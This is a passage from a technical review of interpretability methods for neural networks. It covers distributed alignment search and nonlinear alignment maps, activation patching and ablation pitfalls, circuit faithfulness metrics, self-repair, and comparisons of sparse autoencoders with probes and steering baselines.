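The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random initial weights satisfy input-injectivity with probability 1, and a later proof extends this to trained transformers. Ordinary ReLU networks can violate it, but Sutter and colleagues checked 1,280,000 inputs to their small equality network, repeated the check ten times, and found no two inputs with the same activation. Output-surjectivity can fail in language models with large vocabularies, because some output layers can never rank certain tokens first, though this seems to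 be rare in practice.

The proof essentially builds a lookup table. In a simplified version, we number the inputs and have the map translate the activation for input $n$ into the code $(n, n)$. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so it determines the value of any variable, including "left pair matches".

Next, we copy the first coordinate from input 7 into the run on input 3. This gives (7,3), which no ordinary input produces, so we can choose which activation it translates back into. We work out what the algorithm would output with its left variable from input 7 and everything else from input 3. If the output is "yes", we translate (7,3) into an unused activation that makes the network output "yes". An unused one is always available because there are uncountably many such activations and only countably many codes.

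This construction depends on which answer each activation leads to, but not on how the network computes that answer, so it works for every algorithm that solves the task. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting.

### Maps that training can find

An alignment map may exist that no training procedure can find, so Sutter and colleagues repeated the DAS experiments with reversible neural networks as the maps. These networks are nonlinear but easy to invert by design, so one can still swap coordinates and translate back.

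Their equality network had three layers of 16 neurons and answered over 99% of ordinary inputs correctly. With linear maps, the algorithm that checks both pairs aligned much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones. A researcher might reasonably conclude from this drop that the network first represents the two equalities separately and has combined them by the third layer. With the reversible maps, the drop disappeared and alignment was nearly perfect at every layer.

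They also tried networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task. The most complex map still reached over 80% accuracy in the best of five runs. As the networks trained, progressively simpler maps began to score well.

The results were starker for indirect object identification. In this task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, then describes Kristi giving something to someone. The model should predict "Juana". The proposed algorithm's one internal variable records whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm picks the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training.

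Reversible maps aligned the algorithm with randomly initialised Pythia models of all four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, with 100% accuracy. They also aligned it, less accurately, with the trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learn the task. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every checkpoint, including the first. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect alignment only later in training. The linear map's score roughly followed the model's accuracy and was close to perfect only at the end.

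The random models do not solve the task, so they violate the theorem's fifth assumption. They can still score 100% because the researchers calculated the score only from runs with a swap. In those runs, the map determines which activation the later layers receive, and it can learn to supply one that leads to the right answer. The training curve for the smallest random model fits this explanation. The map's loss stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then dropped suddenly, as if the map had just learned the task.

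In their most telling experiment, Sutter and colleagues used networks whose algorithm they already knew. The task was to compute $(A \wedge B) \vee (B \wedge C)$, where each letter says whether a pair of inputs matches. One algorithm computes the two bracketed parts first. Another computes $B$ and $(A \vee C)$, then combines them. The two algorithms always give the same answer but use different internal variables.

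In a network trained to use the version with two brackets at its second layer, a linear map aligned that version perfectly and the rival only about 75% of the time. In another network trained to use the rival, a linear map aligned the rival perfectly and the two-bracket version about 65% of the time. With a reversible map, both algorithms aligned almost perfectly with both networks, so a researcher who used only that map could not tell which algorithm either network had learned.

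The reversible maps failed on a third proposed algorithm for hierarchical equality, which copies the first object and computes everything else in one step. Its score stayed around 50% with every map. When the researchers cut the training set from 1,280,000 swaps to 1,000, the reversible map scored over 99% on those 1,000. With the full set, it scored no higher than 55% even on its own training data. The lookup table exists in theory, but it was too large for that map to learn.

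### Testing the map on new inputs

The reversible maps in these experiments mostly passed tests on new examples, which a map that had merely memorised its training examples should fail. Sutter and colleagues' main scores come from unseen data, including those for the two networks with known algorithms, where the wrong algorithm still aligned almost perfectly.

A more demanding test did separate the trained model from the random one. In the main language experiment, the test sentences were new but used names that had appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing the maps, even complex maps failed on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the reversible map still aligned perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. Apparently, the maps for the random model had learned particular names, while the trained model represented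 name order in a way that carried over to new names.

Geiger and colleagues make generalisation central to their reply. They accept the theorem, and are even inclined to say that a network implements any algorithm that some map can align with it, because such a map gives perfect control over the network in principle. In their view, the circuit that never reads $d_1$ therefore implements the two-step algorithm in a minimal sense. But they argue that not every such claim explains something. A good explanation should let us predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried, or after further training, and a map that has little to do with how the network works is unlikely to support such predictions.

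Huang and colleagues (2025) used linear maps to find causal variables and then predicted how models would behave on variants of a task. For example, the currency shouldn't matter when a model judges whether a price lies between two numbers. If the model handles a price in Turkish lira with the same algorithm it uses for Canadian dollars, it will probably answer correctly.

This seems like the right standard, but under it a high alignment score is evidence for an algorithm only when the test inputs differ from the training inputs in a way that a memorising map could not handle. Geiger and colleagues overstate how hard the unwanted maps are to find. They write that reversible networks could not learn them, but this is true only for the algorithm that copies the first object.

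Even the test with new names has limits. It exposed a random network, but Sutter and colleagues did not use it to compare two algorithms on the same trained network. The map for the circuit with the unused bit would pass any such test, because its rule about whether two bits agree holds for every input.

### Charging the map for its complexity

Researchers could also penalise complex maps, as they have tried to do with probes. The training results suggest that complexity is informative, since random models needed deep maps while trained models needed only shallow or linear maps. Sutter and colleagues note that Arora and colleagues (2024) have already adapted control tasks to causal abstraction.

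It is hard to decide how heavily to penalize a map's complexity. Suppose a linear map scores 90% and a two-layer map scores 100%. The extra 10 points might reflect information that the network stores nonlinearly, or they might come from computation done by the map itself. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide, and they call this the non-linear representation dilemma. A penalty would also do little to prevent the circuit with the unused bit from matching the wrong algorithm, because the map that produces the match is only one short rule.

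### Is it fair to assume linearity?

Linear maps would avoid much of the problem if networks stored their variables linearly. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that transformers must do so because of their architecture. Attention copies information between tokens by multiplying activations by a matrix, and the final layer turns activations into token scores in the same way. If one of these linear steps reads a feature from an activation $h$ as $w^\top h$, every activation with the same value of that feature must have the same component along $w$. The feature therefore occupies the same linear subspace in every context.

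The proof is valid, but it counts something as a feature only if a linear step can read it. It therefore shows that the network linearly stores whatever it reads linearly, but not how much of the network's computation this covers. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features that help determine which tokens the model attends to may be different. The MLP blocks in every layer are another gap, because a hidden layer can read an XOR pattern that no linear step can. An algorithm's intermediate variables may be what these blocks combine.

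In their own experiment, they trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. With other random seeds, some models arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs. A nonlinear output layer therefore allows a model to store information nonlinearly but doesn't always lead it to do so.

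Saurez and colleagues also found linear structure in ordinary language models. They took a direction from the activation for a word such as "France" and used it to classify descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In LLaMA3-8B, this method picked the right country out of five 83% of the time and the right emotion out of six 52% of the time. Both figures come from the best single attention head for the task, which inflates them somewhat, but the method used no labelled descriptions to find the directions.

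Training may also favour linear storage. According to *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations*, a model with limited space that is trained to predict the next token preserves the feature combinations that are both common in the data and useful for prediction, and stores them in a form that linear probes can read. This would explain why linear methods work so often, but it implies that rarer or less useful combinations may be harder to find.

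The best-known apparent counterexample comes from Engels and colleagues (2025), who found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Sutter and colleagues cite this as evidence of nonlinear encoding, while Geiger and colleagues cite it as evidence of linear features with more than one dimension. The second description seems better. Seven points on a circle lie in a plane, which is a linear subspace, so DAS can swap the day by setting $k = 2$. A straight line can also separate any one day from the other six. The circle shows that not every concept is a single direction, but it is consistent with the broader hypothesis that includes subspaces.

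Recurrent networks provide a clearer exception. Geiger and colleagues describe how Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks represented each symbol with a direction and each position with a different order of magnitude. The researchers compared this arrangement to the layers of an onion.

In a simplified version with two symbols, A adds to the first coordinate and B to the second. The symbol in first position adds 1 and the symbol in second position adds 0.1:

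| Sequence | Activation | Second symbol |
|---|---|---|
| BB | (0, 1.1) | B |
| BA | (0.1, 1) | A |
| AB | (1, 0.1) | B |
| AA | (1.1, 0) | A |

All four activations lie on one straight line, and the second symbol alternates between B and A along it, so no linear probe can separate B from A. The network could still recover the second symbol by first finding the larger contribution and subtracting it.

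This code is linear in the sense that each activation is a sum of one vector per symbol and position. It shows why *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility, the stronger condition that a linear reader can also recover the features. DAS needs something close to linear accessibility, because it has to isolate a variable before swapping it.

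Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had turned out to be nonlinear. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that find nonlinear structure in language models, including one by White and colleagues (2021) in which nonlinear probes recovered grammar better than linear ones. But a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the structure, and a representation that seems nonlinear can turn out to be linear under better labels, as the Othello result shows.

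A linear map is therefore a reasonable starting point for language models, although linear swaps can also mislead by activating pathways the network doesn't normally use. A linear map's failure is harder to interpret. In the task with three pairs, the linear score for the version with two brackets rose in the last two layers early in training and then fell, while reversible maps stayed nearly perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned that algorithm in a simple form and later stored its variables nonlinearly. The network may equally have stopped using the algorithm. The reversible maps can't distinguish these explanations, because they also scored highly on algorithms that the networks were not trained to use.

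## When do interventions on a network mislead?

Interventions such as the swaps in the last section can succeed by activating a pathway the network doesn't normally use. A failed intervention can also mislead, because later layers sometimes compensate for the change. Researchers who know about these errors can check for most of them fairly easily.

### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching has several other names. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation among them. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the method with two prompts and three runs:

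1. Run the model on the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run it on the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the target prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one.

If patching an activation moves the model's output towards "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer in that context. If the output doesn't change, the relevant information is probably elsewhere. Researchers usually repeat the patching for many layers, tokens and pairs of prompts.

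Patching can detect only information that differs between the two prompts. If both prompts call for a city, a component that works out that the answer should be a city has about the same output in both runs, so patching it changes almost nothing. To find that component, a researcher would need a source prompt that calls for another kind of word, such as "The Eiffel Tower was built in the year".

Counting how often an intervention flips the model's answer misses small effects, so many researchers instead use the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for a wrong one.

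The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the component's output. Suppose an attention head outputs (10, 1) when the next word should be "Mary" and (10, −1) when it should be "John". The first number indicates that a name comes next, and the second indicates which name. On the "Mary" prompt, zero ablation replaces the output with (0, 0), which deletes both pieces of information. Mean ablation uses the average over both prompts, (10, 0), which deletes only the choice of name. Resample ablation uses the output from the "John" prompt, (10, −1), which keeps the signal that a name comes next but reverses the choice of name. Some researchers add random noise instead, but both noise and zeros can push the model's activations far from their usual values.

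Researchers also choose whether to intervene on nodes or edges. If a head feeds two later components, ablating the head changes the input to both, while ablating one of the edges changes the input to only one.

### One circuit, many scores

A circuit is a set of components and connections that is thought to carry out a task. Wang and colleagues (2023) traced a circuit for indirect object identification, the two-name task from the last section, in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. In their account, "S-Inhibition" heads signal where the repeated name appears, and "Name Mover" heads use this signal to copy the other name to the output.

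To test the circuit, they ablated everything outside it and calculated

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{logit difference of the circuit alone}}{\text{logit difference of the full model}}.$$

Researchers call this score faithfulness, though it measures only whether the circuit reproduces the output. Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 87%. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) rescored the same circuit with small changes to the method.

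| Change to the method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Use resampled values instead of means | Lower |
| Ignore which tokens the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Use more prompts to calculate the means | Higher |
| Average the percentages for single prompts | Much higher |

Ablating edges at the specified tokens matches the original hypothesis best, yet it gave a median score well over 100%.

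The choice in the last row of the table can look harmless. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average, 2, by the full model's, 2.25, gives a score of 89%. Scoring each prompt separately gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. In the real data, a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

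Other circuits have scores far from 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit in Pythia-70m with a score of 348% and one in Google's Gemma with 7%.

The ablation method can determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a program, so its algorithm was known. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit has to include the edge, whereas resampling replaces it with identical information, so the circuit can leave the edge out. In an earlier study, three automatic circuit-search algorithms had seemed to fail on this model, but the study had run them with resampling and compared their results with the zero-ablation circuit. When Miller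 and colleagues used the same ablation method for the search and the reference circuit, edge-based versions of all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Scoring a circuit with several ablation methods would show how much the result depends on the method. Reporting the spread across prompts would show whether a good average comes from large errors in opposite directions canceling out.

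### A direction that works only when patched

Researchers can also patch a single direction and leave the rest of an activation alone. If $v$ has length 1, patching from a source activation $h'$ into $h$ gives

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v^\top h' - v^\top h)\,v.$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can go wrong in a network with three hidden neurons. For an input $x$, the neurons' activations $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ are $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The third neuron carries the input to the output. The first is disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

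Now take $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out the third neuron. The hidden activation is (1, 0, 1) for the input 1 and (5, 0, 5) for the input 5. Their components along $v$ differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the first activation and produces (3, 2, 1). The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for an input of 5. This works for any two inputs. A researcher might conclude that the network carries its input along $v$, although nothing along $v$ affects the output in a normal run. The difference along $v$ came from the first neuron, and the patch moved it into the second.

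Replacing both neurons completely exposes the problem. This gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.

The same effect can occur in the MLP blocks of transformers. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of the hidden dimensions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction to swap, to try to make the model predict the wrong name. They applied it to the MLP block in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found contributes almost nothing to the name task, and to the residual stream after the same layer.

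| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part the output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the Name Mover heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual-stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

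A fall of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the researchers remove the part that doesn't affect the output, and patching the whole block slightly helps the model find the right name. The residual-stream direction passes both checks.

They found a similar pattern for facts in GPT2-XL, a larger model. Intervening on a learned MLP direction could make the model output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location, but the effect disappeared under the same two checks. They recommend running DAS on the residual stream because every earlier contribution at a token passes through it.

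### Does the direction deserve the name "illusion"?

The researchers who developed DAS disagreed, arguing in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) that the first check would reject a correct answer in the toy network. They apply it to the third neuron, which everyone agrees carries the input. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. By their calculation, patching with the second part alone changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

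This result depends on leaving the second part at its shorter length of about 0.45. The patching formula requires a length of 1, and Makelov and colleagues rescale it. Rescaling brings the output to exactly 5, although Wu and colleagues expect it to increase the loss. However, the supposedly illusory direction then passes as well. The output layer reads only one direction, (0, 2, 1), so the part of either vector that it uses lies along that direction, and the toy network is too small for this check to distinguish the two.

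Wu and colleagues have stronger objections to the language-model experiments. They regard flipping 4% of answers as finding nothing, since their own studies often reach about 85%. The logit difference can also exaggerate a patch's effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference falls by half, but the model's answer stays the same. In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts, so it only had to learn to produce one particular answer.

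Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often share a signal, so one that shifts the logit difference by nearly half matters even if it rarely flips the answer on its own. They tested the name-task directions on new names, objects and sentence templates. They also replaced the MLP block's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This last result seems to be decisive evidence that the patch doesn't show what the block learned. It doesn't settle every case, because a block could contain two real signals that normally cancel out. They think this is unlikely to be common but can't rule it out.

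### Activations the network never produces

Anyone who compared the patched activation (3, 2, 1) with normal ones would have been suspicious, because the second neuron is otherwise always 0. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) shows that ordinary patching often produces abnormal activations like this one. Suppose the normal activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre.

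They measured this for three methods: patching with a difference between means, replacing activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and a version of DAS. In each case, the distribution of altered activations differed from the natural one by more than two natural samples differed from each other. This comparison is a useful routine check, but failing it doesn't invalidate an experiment, because a claim about the output can still be correct if the difference doesn't affect later layers. The danger is that an unusual activation may activate a hidden pathway that happens to give the expected answer, or change behaviour that the researchers aren't measuring.

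Grant and colleagues also added a term to DAS training that keeps the altered activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the term reduced the difference between the two without lowering accuracy. On synthetic tasks, a modified version of the term made interventions work better on unfamiliar inputs. They present it as a first step because it reduces all unusual activations without identifying the harmful ones.

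### Finding a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues (2022) reasoned that the best place to change a fact should be where the model stores it. They developed ROME, which rewrites a fact by editing the weights of one MLP block, and used causal tracing to choose the block. In one example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3% after the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding noise to the subject's tokens lowers this to 0.1%. Researchers then restore the original activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the probability returns.

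*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing effects with editing success on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already got right. At layer 6, the layer usually edited with ROME, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

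Part of the explanation may be that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing and strengthening facts, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation. Of these tasks, tracing was most useful for the one in which the edited model also received a noisy subject.

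They suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Makelov and colleagues describe how this could happen. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as changing one direction in the MLP block's activations. When they removed the part of this direction that doesn't affect the output, the score fell below 0.001 out of 1. An edit can therefore work through a dormant pathway, even in a block that never stored the fact.

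A successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer. Researchers using editing as evidence should also edit layers where tracing finds nothing and check whether those edits work equally well. Tracing may still correctly identify where the information is during a normal run, but that is a different question from where to change it.

### Later layers that compensate

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so might train it to compensate for missing parts.

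Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single attention heads. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the right token's logit without passing through later components. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head adds 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. In one study, ablating each head of Pythia-1B over a million tokens revealed self-repair for many of the later heads. Other model families gave similar results. The compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

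Some self-repair requires no backup component. Before calculating its logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the remaining contributions grow slightly. Suppose the right token's logit is 10, of which the head adds 0.5, and everything else grows by 2%. The new logit is $9.5 \times 1.02 = 9.69$, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for 30% of self-repair.

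Other heads also contribute to self-repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) ablated the three main Name Mover heads in the name task and found that two heads that normally oppose the correct name accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

Layers may also correct each other in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous one added. The average cosine similarity between the contributions of neighbouring layers was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. The next layer also adjusted its correction to the size of the previous layer's contribution.

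This could look like self-repair. If one layer adds 1.0 to a logit and the next removes 0.3, ablating the first may lower the logit by only 0.7, because the second no longer removes anything. This can't fully explain self-repair, though, since Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2, where self-repair does occur.

Researchers can detect self-repair by comparing a head's direct effect with the total effect of ablating it. They can then hold later components at their original outputs to see which ones compensate, or ablate suspected backups together with the head.

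### Thousands of explanations for one network

Even a circuit that reproduces a network's output perfectly may be one of many that do. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to check every possible circuit. In one network, which computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, or about 45,500 in total.

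One circuit can have several interpretations because someone has to decide which activations count as 0 and which as 1. A neuron that adds two binary inputs has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible pairs. It computes OR if the cut-off lies between 0 and 1, and AND if the cut-off lies between 1 and 2. The gates in later layers have to fit this choice, which rules out some combinations but often leaves many.

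The count of 85 may overstate the number of distinct circuits, because it doesn't exclude circuits that contain smaller ones. But the researchers got a similar result when they started from the algorithm. They tested two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect alignments with the same network, including some for each algorithm. They found these without the trained nonlinear maps that Sutter and colleagues used.

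As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models learn far more tasks than that, so they may have fewer alternative circuits than these results suggest. But the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

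Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if they all predict and control the network's behaviour. In their experiments, preferring simpler explanations did not narrow the candidates to one. A better check is to search for another explanation that scores equally well, then find an intervention for which the two predict different outputs.

### Changing two components at once

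Patching one component at a time may never distinguish between two hypotheses about a network. Suppose component B normally copies component A, so that $b = a$, and both are 0 in the original run. One hypothesis is that the output equals $b$, and another is that it equals $b + a(b-a)$. If we set A to 1, B copies it and both hypotheses predict 1. If we set only B to 2, both predict 2. But if we set A to 1 and B to 2 together, the first predicts 2 and the second predicts 3.

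Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculate how much single patches can miss. They assume linear connections between components and consider every hypothesis that is a polynomial of degree three or less. Single patches miss 30% of the dimensions of this space of hypotheses when there are two components, and 71.4% when there are five.

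Connections in real models are less tidy. In 185 runs on three language models, patching a single component always gave some evidence about a hypothesis of this kind, but the evidence was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the mean square of the interaction expected from the connection was more than ten times as large when the researchers patched both components as when they patched one.

They also propose a direct test of whether a component's effect stays the same when an earlier component changes. Researchers replace B's output and measure the effect, once with A unchanged and once with A altered. In the example, changing $b$ from 0 to 2 raises the output by 2 under both hypotheses when $a = 0$. When $a = 1$, it raises the output by 2 under the first hypothesis and by 4 under the second.

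Kadu and colleagues applied this test to the name-task circuit in GPT-2 small. Changing an S-Inhibition head altered the effect of a Name Mover head by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. A replication on 24 new prompts met their preset size limits on all eight sentence templates. Measuring the Name Mover head alone therefore seems to give a good estimate of its effect when the S-Inhibition head is also changed. Kadu and colleagues still describe the result as exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

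## Do sparse autoencoders outperform simpler methods?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually don't outperform simpler methods, at least when researchers already know what they are looking for. In the main comparisons published in 2025, SAEs did worse than prompting and fine-tuning at controlling a model's output, and worse than linear probes and difference-in-means at detecting concepts. They are more useful for finding things that nobody thought to label, although simpler methods can sometimes find them too.

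SAEs became popular because, unlike probes and patching experiments, they seemed not to depend on a researcher's guess about what matters. A probe needs labels and a patching experiment needs a component or direction to patch, whereas an SAE needs only activations. Many researchers hoped SAEs would recover the units that the network itself uses. Some hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to check safety properties, such as that the model will never lie (Paulo and Belrose, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*).

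### How an SAE works

An SAE has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$, with one strength per feature. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) and adds the results to get $\hat{h}$, an approximation of $h$. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, has activations of 2,304 numbers, and a typical SAE for it might have 73,728 features.

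Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the sum of the strengths, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activation exactly as 3 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1), or as 5 times (0.6, 0.8). The penalty is $7\lambda$ with two features and $5\lambda$ with one, so training favours the single feature.

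All three directions have length 1. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers usually impose this limit because an SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty without making the code any sparser. For example, halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would halve the penalty.

Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest strengths and set the rest to zero, while JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature.

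### Giving the features labels

With tens of thousands of features to label, researchers usually have language models write the labels. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical procedure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. For each feature, they showed OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini up to 15 texts that strongly activated the feature and asked for a short description of it. A separate GPT-4o-mini model then used the description to predict which of 100 other texts would activate the feature. Half of those texts activated it, so guessing would score 50%.

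An early forum post, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, reports that SAE features scored higher on a test of this kind than single neurons or random directions. It also describes a feature whose label was too narrow. The label was "the dollar sign symbol, which represents amounts in financial data", but the feature was also active on the pound and euro signs, and slightly more strongly on the pound than on the dollar.

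### AxBench

A feature may not be useful even if its label predicts when it is active. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested usefulness in *AXBENCH* by comparing SAEs with simpler methods at detecting a concept in text and at steering a model to express it. They used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the labels of published SAE features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly represented it.

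The supervised methods used 144 training examples per concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, and the negative examples were ordinary responses from the model under study. The detection test also included harder negatives that used a word related to the concept, but in a different sense.

To test steering, the researchers intervened on the model while it answered everyday instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a low rating reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero makes the overall score zero.

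| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning, three versions | 0.615 to 0.741 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen using the labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | not tested | 0.914 |

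ReFT-r1 is a new method from the same paper, which trains one direction for detection and steering together.

Most of the SAEs' deficit in detection came from how features were chosen. When Wu and colleagues chose features using the labelled examples instead of the features' automatic labels, the average score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that automatic labels tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. However, a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so the detection test may not show much about how well any method reads a model's activations.

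Better labels might not improve steering, since the features chosen with labelled examples steered slightly worse. SAEs did steer better than linear probes, which had been among the best detectors. Difference-in-means beat SAEs on 58.7% of concepts, counting ties as half, and prompting beat them on 94.5%. The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B were also at a disadvantage because they were trained on the version of the model before instruction tuning.

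Jailbreaks can get round prompting, and prompting reveals nothing about the model's internals. These limits are reasons to want a good steering method, but they don't favour SAEs over ReFT-r1 or difference-in-means.

### Probing 113 datasets

SAEs might be more useful where ordinary probes perform poorly. If a few features capture the right concept, a probe limited to those features should be less likely to learn noise. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no datasets for tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. They ran the main experiments on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

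For each task, they found the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, then trained a logistic regression on those features. The rival methods, which included ordinary logistic regression and a small neural network, used the raw activations. The researchers tried four difficult conditions:

- **Scarce data:** as few as two training examples.
- **Class imbalance:** one class made up as little as 5% of the data.
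- **Label noise:** up to half of the training labels were flipped.
- **Covariate shift:** the test inputs differed from the training inputs, for example by being in another language.

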